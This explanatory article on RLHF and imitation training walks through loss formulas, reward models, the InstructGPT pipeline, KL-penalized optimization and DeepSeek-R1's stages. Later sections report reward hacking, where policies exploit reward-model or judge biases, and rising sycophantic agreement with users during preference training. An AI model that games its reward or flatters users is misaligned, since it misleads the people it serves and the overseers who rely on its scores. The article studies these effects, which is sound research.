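# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the imitation objective in language model training

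## Next-token imitation and human preferences as training signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of what it writes. It comes late in training, after the model has processed trillions of words of text and learned to imitate them one small piece at a time. Two different signals therefore shape a chatbot's behaviour. Imitation supplies a target for every word or part of a word, while a preference judgement usually supplies one verdict on a whole response.

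### Imitation, one token at a time

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token. The model is what reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, a rule that gives probabilities for actions in each situation. They write it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

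Let $x$ be a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The equation is exact, since it only applies the chain rule of probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the imitation loss is that sum with its sign reversed:

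$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Other names for it are cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood, and minimizing it is the same thing as maximum likelihood training. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the training text answers "The capital is Paris." With invented probabilities, and leaving out the end token, the loss looks like this:

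| Token | Probability under the model | Loss term ($-\ln p$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| capital | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole sentence | 0.072 | 2.63 |

A training step raises the probability of all five tokens. The push on each correct token's raw score is one minus its current probability, so "capital" gets a push of 0.6 and the full stop a push of 0.1. The context at each position is the real text, so the model learns to predict "Paris" after "The capital is" even if it would have started the sentence differently when generating its own text.

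The loss also does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. The term for "Paris" is 0.22 whether the other 20% is on "Lyon", which would be wrong, or on "the", which could begin a correct answer such as "the city of Paris".

Pretraining applies this loss to an enormous and mixed body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, the researcher Nathan Lambert points out that a base model asked for the capital of France might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by continuing with the same loss on chosen example responses. The one change to the formula is a mask, which appears in the training objective of *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a paper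 on an agent that does online research:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the tokens of the entire conversation. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens the assistant wrote and 0 for the user's instructions and text returned by tools, so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Developers also use a lower learning rate in SFT than in pretraining. The open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, according to the RLHF Book.

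### Preferences between whole responses

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. For the same question about France, response A might be "The capital is Paris" and response B "France has many fine cities, and one of them is the capital." If a labeler picks A, the record contains the prompt, both responses and the choice, but not which words led the labeler to make it.

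To turn many such choices into a numerical score, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the full title of the same book), sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and A beats B with probability $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a reward that can be any number, gives

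$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

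The model also assumes a single scale of quality. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. People's choices need not follow this rule, and Lambert calls the model a useful approximation. A single comparison also provides little information. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparison can hide how strongly someone preferred the winner.

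A reward model is a neural network that produces $r$ for any prompt and response. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its output layer with a small one that turns the internal state at the last token into a single number. They then fit it by minimizing, over all the pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. If the reward model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is much stronger. This is maximum likelihood again, but the data are now choices between texts and no longer the texts themselves.

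### InstructGPT and the three-stage pipeline

The standard order of these steps comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues took the approach from earlier work on summarization and applied it to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. They also explained the problem with imitation, which is that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

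The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 passes. The imitation loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The best stopping point therefore differed between imitation loss and human preference, even on examples written to be imitated.

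For the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy size because they found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

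The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers trained reward models on four groups of labelers and found that they predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. That is close to the level at which one labeler predicts another. (An agreement rate of 73% does not mean a typical reward difference of 1. Two independent labelers who each pick A with probability 0.73 agree only about 61% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, 73% agreement would need a gap of about 1.6.)

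The third stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the SFT model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French–English translation, and the researchers largely fixed this by mixing in updates that raise the probability of pretraining text. The training objective for the final InstructGPT models therefore included both the reward and the original imitation loss.

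In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Both figures combine the effects of SFT and the preference stages. A better comparison for the preference stages alone is with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, a difference of almost exactly 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale.

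The prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results also held on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Still, the judges were a small group of contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to those people's preferences, not to human values in general.

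### What labs have added or replaced

Textbooks still describe the three stages, but production systems rarely go through them only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The amount of data has also grown. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them generated by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs.

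Many preference judgements no longer come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of the preference pairs for the open model Olmo 3, and that a fixed heuristic with no judge produced another 125,000. AI judges can also supply the reward directly. In *Marco DeepResearch*, a cheap model scores every response and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one.

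The trained model may inherit the judge's biases. The evidence from Olmo 3 is mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the preference stage and stayed high afterwards. But training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the heuristic pairs alone, so the AI judge does not appear to be the main cause of the increase.

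The larger change is that the reward can come from an automatic checker. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with tests, a short piece of code can check whether a response is correct, so no reward model is needed. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In Tülu 3 it was a small last stage on about 10,000 prompts. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, it was the central part of training. According to Lambert, the developers first ran SFT on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, then reinforcement learning on checkable problems until the scores levelled off. They then ran SFT again on about 800,000 examples, most of them the model's own filtered solutions. Only the last stage used reward models for general preferences, alongside the checkers.

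By 2026 several labs had added a step after that. They train separate specialist models, for instance in coding or mathematics, and merge them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model writes responses, and the specialists supply a target for each token. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4. The pipeline therefore ends with token-by-token imitation again, this time of a stronger model instead of a human author. Leading closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude also go through many rounds of training, but their makers do not publish full recipes, so this account relies on the labs that do.

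How much preference tuning remains in a training recipe depends on the task. *WildTrace* (2026) lists three typical components of current recipes: SFT, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards often skips preference tuning entirely. The two accounts can be reconciled because the guide's readers start from an instruction-tuned model released by someone else, which may well have gone through preference tuning already. Most requests for advice, explanation or prose have no checker, so their reward still usually comes from learned or AI-given preferences.

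### One action or a sequence of actions

Wherever the score comes from, a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a definition of an action. Language models allow two definitions, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the trajectory-wise and token-wise perspectives.

One formulation treats the whole response as a single action. Given a prompt, the policy picks one response and receives a reward, and the episode ends. This is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where the player pulls one lever and sees one payout. Another formulation treats every token as an action, which makes generation a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a problem in which each decision changes the situation for the next. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level MDP formally. The state $s_t$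 is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text.

| | Bandit | Token-level MDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | A complete response | One token |
| Decisions in "The capital is Paris." | 1 | 5 |
| Options per decision, with a vocabulary of 50,000 | About $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token responses | 50,000 |
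| Reward | $r(x, y)$ | $r(s_t, a_t)$ at each step, often zero until the last |

The bandit and the MDP describe the same policy. By the factorization above, the log-probability of the bandit's one action is the sum of the log-probabilities of the MDP's five actions. The environment adds no randomness between tokens, since appending a given token to a given text always produces the same state. That changes when an agent calls a tool or waits for a user, because text the policy did not write then enters the state.

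InstructGPT treats a response both as a single action and as a sequence of token-level actions. Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a bandit, but they apply the KL penalty at each token and train a value function, a second network that PPO uses to estimate the future reward from a partial response. Rafailov and colleagues find it contradictory that classical RLHF learns its reward as if responses were single actions and then optimizes token by token. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) favour the bandit description. They argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary because only complete responses receive a true reward.

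The choice also affects what a preference pair can teach. In the token-level version of the Bradley–Terry model, a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t} r(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_{t} r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)$$

Suppose the response "The capital is Paris." has a total reward of 2. All of it could come from "Paris", or each of the five tokens could contribute 0.4. Both assignments give the response the same probability of being preferred to any other response, so a single comparison cannot distinguish them.

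## Why preference learning starts from an imitation-trained model

In most reinforcement learning, the policy starts with random parameters and improves by trial and error. In RLHF, as Lambert notes, the policy starts as a pretrained language model that already has many abilities. The strongest reason to pretrain first is that a random policy would almost never produce text worth rewarding. Text is also a far larger and cheaper source of information than human comparisons, and the reward model needs knowledge of language as much as the policy does.

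### A policy can only reinforce what it samples

In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, the policy writes a response $y$, receives a reward, and changes its parameters by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, r(x, y) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and the reward and the step size $\eta$ determine how far to go. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong answer causes no update. Most current algorithms subtract the average reward of several samples from each sample's reward, but when every sample scores 0, the differences are also 0 and there is still no update.

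Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, answers are 20 tokens long and a million different answers would be acceptable. There are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, possible answers, so a policy that picks tokens at random succeeds about once in $10^{88}$ tries and will never receive a reward. If a model trained on text instead has a 0.8 probability at each token of continuing toward an acceptable answer, it succeeds with probability $0.8^{20} = 0.0115$, or about once in 87 tries. A few hundred samples will then include some successes to reinforce.

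Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this directly. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation ("life is like a box of chocolates..."), with no credit for getting close, and measured how often each model produced it before and after training:

| Unmodified model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
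| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model never produced the quotation, so it learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 42.8%, the same reinforcement learning raised it to 100%. When the researchers instead used fine-tuning to suppress the quotation, all four models stayed at zero.

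The barrier depends on the reward as well as on the starting model. When Clay and colleagues used a reward based on how many edits separated the output from the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a single competition mathematics problem, an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.9% to only 10% with a pass/fail reward, but to 92% when an AI judge gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. There is no fixed threshold, since a starting rate of about 3.5% had been enough for the quotation. The mathematics result was idealized, because the model was trained and tested on the same problem and the judge knew what to look for. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, say they tried rewarding intermediate steps at scale but gave up because steps were hard to define and check, and the policy could easily exploit the judge.

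*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) gives a theoretical version of the same result, for a simplified language model in which each prompt has exactly one correct response, $N$ tokens long. If the base model gives that response probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards needed to learn it grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the base model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow as $k^N$, where $k$ is the vocabulary size. But if the learner can check after each token whether the response is still correct, the worst case grows only as $N \times k$. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, $k^N$ is about $10^{94}$ and $N \times k$ is one million. So a random start is impractical mainly because the reward arrives only at the end of the response.

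A reward model for human preferences gives a graded score to any text, rather than zero to everything that falls short. But it learned those scores from comparisons between readable answers, so there is no reason to think its scores for strings of random tokens would lead a policy towards English.

Imitation happens to be good preparation for this kind of search. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure how well a model covers good responses with

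$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. With $N = 100$, this is the share of responses drawn from $\pi_D$ to which the model gives less than about a hundredth of their probability under $\pi_D$, so a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed, where the model writes $N$ responses and a scorer picks the best. They describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood, though they think reinforcement learning also needs some form of it.

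They also prove that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect. Roughly, this is because the logarithmic loss rises steeply as the probability given to a real text approaches zero. If a model gives a text a probability of 1 in 1,000 when it should be 1 in 10, its loss on that text is 4.6 higher, so training pushes it to keep some probability on everything that people write. A lower loss doesn't always mean better coverage, though. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's distance from the data distribution kept shrinking during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

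### Text carries more information than comparisons

Imitation provides a target at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can give an untrained model at most $\log_2 50{,}000 = 15.6$ bits of information. A trained model predicts most tokens better, so it gets less information from each. In the earlier example, "The capital is Paris." had a loss of 2.63, which is 3.8 bits over five tokens.

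A comparison between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the responses are. Disagreement among labelers reduces that further. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates of 68% in an early summarization project and 72% for InstructGPT. If all labelers are equally reliable and make independent errors, these rates mean that a labeler picks the better response 80% or 83% of the time, respectively. Each comparison would then provide only about 0.28 or 0.35 bits.

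The rankings collected for InstructGPT carry little information. Labelers ranked at most nine responses per prompt, and nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so each ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. The rankings for all 33,000 prompts therefore carry at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, the size of a text file of about 13,000 words. By contrast, DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Guo and colleagues.

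The 76 kilobytes of comparison data contain too little information to teach a model grammar, facts and programming, so that knowledge has to come from another source. But the number of bits does not measure how much each signal matters for behaviour. Most of the information in a web page is irrelevant to how an assistant should answer, while a comparison bears directly on it. Together with the demonstrations, the comparisons were enough for labelers to prefer a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

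Comparisons also take work, because someone has to read both responses, whereas the text for pretraining already exists. AI judges reduce that work. For R1's reward model, Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomized, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. An automatic checker takes even less work, but its verdict provides no more information per response. In DeepSeek's first reasoning runs, one pass/fail result could cover as many as 65,536 tokens.

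### The reward model needs pretraining too

A reward model has to learn to recognize a factual error, an evasive answer or a bug in a program from comparisons alone. If it started from random parameters, it would also have to learn English from those 76 kilobytes of rankings, so it starts from a language model instead. In InstructGPT-style training, according to Lambert, that model is the instruction-tuned checkpoint, which is also the policy's starting point.

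Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that preference models could benefit from an extra training stage between language pretraining and fine-tuning. This stage used millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. The fine-tuning datasets were small and often had little in common with those sources. With only 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. Adding an imitation loss on the better text of each pair also helped. These experiments concern the preference model's pretraining, which is separate from the idea of putting preferences into the policy's own pretraining.

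### What imitation leaves undone

The imitation loss trains the model to reproduce every training text, good or bad. If nine out of ten answers to a question in the data are poor, the model with the lowest loss gives a poor answer 90% of the time. The loss also never indicates that one answer is worse than another. A wrong answer loses probability only because the answers in the data gain it, and a correct answer missing from the data loses probability in the same way.

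Choosing examples carefully helps, but Askell and colleagues point out that developers must then either train on only the very best data and have less of it, or use more data and teach the model to imitate worse examples. Ranked data avoids this tradeoff because a poor answer is still useful as the worse answer in a pair. People can also often recognize a better answer than they could write (the generation-verification gap), so comparisons can in principle train a model to give better answers than those in its demonstrations.

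In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each task had pairs of texts, one better than the other. One copy of a model learned to imitate the better texts, and was counted as correct on a new pair if it gave the better text a higher average log-probability per token. Another copy learned to output a score, using the reward-model loss from the previous section.

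The nine tasks fell into two groups. Six involved a right-or-wrong judgment, such as whether a program passed its tests or whether an action was morally acceptable. In the other three, answers lay on a scale: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a story, and ranking situations by how pleasant they were. Preference modelling was much more accurate than imitation on the scaled tasks, and its advantage often grew with model size. The two methods differed little on the right-or-wrong tasks.

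Three ranked tasks are not many, and the researchers admit that the division is sometimes ambiguous, since code either passes its tests or fails but can also vary in quality. They also suggest that imitation did well on the coding task because their models had already trained on a lot of Python. Most importantly, the experiment tested models as judges of text, not as writers. Askell and colleagues expected a better judge to lead to a better policy after reinforcement learning, but they did not test this here. The coding task already showed a possible problem, as some preference models became less likely to pick a correct program when they had more candidates to choose from. More candidates meant more chances of including an incorrect program that the model rated highly.

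### The optimum of reward maximization with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually has two aims, a high reward and closeness to the imitation-trained reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

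The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. A few lines of algebra give the exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ turns it into one:

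$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, normalized.

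Suppose there are only two answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The results for three values of $\beta$ are:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Second answer's new probability | KL from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the second answer has weight $0.1 \times 7.39 = 0.739$ and the first has weight 0.9, so the second answer's share of the total is $0.739 / 1.639 = 0.45$.

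An answer with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Language models don't give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice a low reference probability makes an answer harder to reach but doesn't rule it out. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a reference probability of $10^{-88}$ would need a reward about 20 points higher to become as likely as an answer that the reference policy almost always gives. The formula also describes only the best policy, and training would still have to sample the answer before it could reinforce it.

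### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 against the second answer. At $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence favours the second answer by a factor of 7.4, which leaves odds of 1.2 to 1 against it.

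The penalty belongs in the objective because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1.00 and 1.01, plain reward maximization would always give the second. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives it 52.5% of the time, which seems about right for two answers of nearly equal quality.

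They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without the KL term degrades the model, they say, while other methods that minimize a KL divergence work well without being reinforcement learning, so they attribute the success to the divergence. That argument looks weaker after the success of reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, Guo and colleagues set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum each time, $m$ replacements would have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $m$. With settings like these, the optimum puts nearly all probability on responses that earn the full reward. The pretrained model still mattered a great deal, but much more because of the responses it could sample than because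 of the penalty.

Real training departs from the formula in other ways. If rewards are random numbers unrelated to the response, the expected reward is the same for every response and $\pi^*$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so training should not change the model. But when Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% after about 400 steps. A Qwen model with a strong mathematical background improved under a similar treatment. Both results appear to come from repeated updates making the model more certain of whatever it already tended to do.

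Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't explain an earlier study's finding that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. They also acknowledge that it gives little guidance on how to choose $\beta$.

### When the evidence is wrong

The posterior is only as good as the reward model. If a reward model gives an extra half point to answers that agree with the user, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^5$, about 148. The mathematics does not distinguish this from a real improvement in quality. Reward over-optimization is when the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure stops rising or falls.

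Guo and colleagues report that when they trained DeepSeek-R1 with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on competitive programming problems fell. In response, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They interpret the decline as the policy exploiting the reward model's biases. But the reward model was not meant to measure programming performance, so some of the decline could be a trade-off between two goals rather than a failure of the reward model.

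A stronger KL penalty may not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI study, compared runs with and without an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the reference model but did not raise the true reward. Stopping training early worked about as well as the penalty.

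Learning to please the grader is a special case in which the bias comes from the people or AI systems that make the comparisons. The increase in sycophantic agreement during Olmo 3's preference stage, described in the previous section, is recent evidence that preference training can have this effect, although the AI judge did not seem to be the main cause in that case. Developers try to keep the most obvious biases out of the data. For R1, Guo and colleagues matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena adjusts its rankings for style because voters may favour longer or better formatted answers regardless of their content.

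Loss of diversity is easiest to see with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a common finding that reasoning models do better after reinforcement learning when they get one or a few tries, but that the base model often catches up when both get many. One interpretation is that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find.

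Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may partly explain why reinforcement learning can lower pass@32. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with and without SFT first. After SFT, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, as in earlier work. Without SFT, it raised both. Their SFT used only one solution per problem, which probably narrowed the range of approaches the model would try.

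### Which imitation stages are necessary

The best-known attempt to skip SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model because they thought human demonstrations might limit the ways of reasoning the model would explore. The rewards came from two rules rather than from preferences. One rule checked whether the answer was correct, and the other checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the right markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

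The model had still learned by imitation, since its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The starting score also matters. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, the number DeepSeek sampled per question. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance would be under 2%.

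As an assistant, R1-Zero was poor. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model with several more stages, and the scores along the way show what each type of training contributed. IF-Eval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 is a win rate that an AI judge decides:

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
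| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after a small SFT stage | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| ...then reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| ...then SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| ...then mixed rewards, including preferences (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored lower on IF-Eval than the base model, which scored 58.6. The first SFT stage raised the score 25 points above R1-Zero's but lowered the mathematics score by 19 points, which later stages recovered. The preference stage produced the largest gain on AlpacaEval. Some of that gain may reflect preferences common to the AI systems that judged both the preference pairs and the benchmark, but human voters also ranked R1 joint first on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, after adjustment for style.

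SFT wasn't needed for learning to reason, but it was very useful for making the model's output readable and getting the model to follow instructions. We can't tell from R1-Zero whether preference learning alone could replace SFT, because its training used no human preferences. The Qwen team found that models given different cold-start SFT data performed about equally well after long reinforcement learning.

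The results of reinforcement learning depend on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics benchmark. They concluded that reinforcement learning needs a large base model. But they also report that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model with specialized mathematical training, reached 22.3% after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. This suggests that suitable training data can partly make up for a model's small size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which one reinforcement learning recipe worked well on Qwen but failed on Llama. It attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text used late in Qwen's pretraining.

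Bansal and colleagues measured how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works, at least for simple problems. They saved copies of their model during a 50-billion-token pretraining run and applied reinforcement learning to each. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, although the model never saw a worked solution after pretraining. Some runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the researchers report the successful ones.

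On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning performed worse than SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. A model four times larger scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more from the training. Like DeepSeek's experiment, this one used answers that a program could check. A fifth of the original pretraining text was mathematics.

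Imitation can also teach a small model to reason better than reinforcement learning does, if there is a stronger model to imitate. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the outputs of R1, a stronger model. The fine-tuned copy scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

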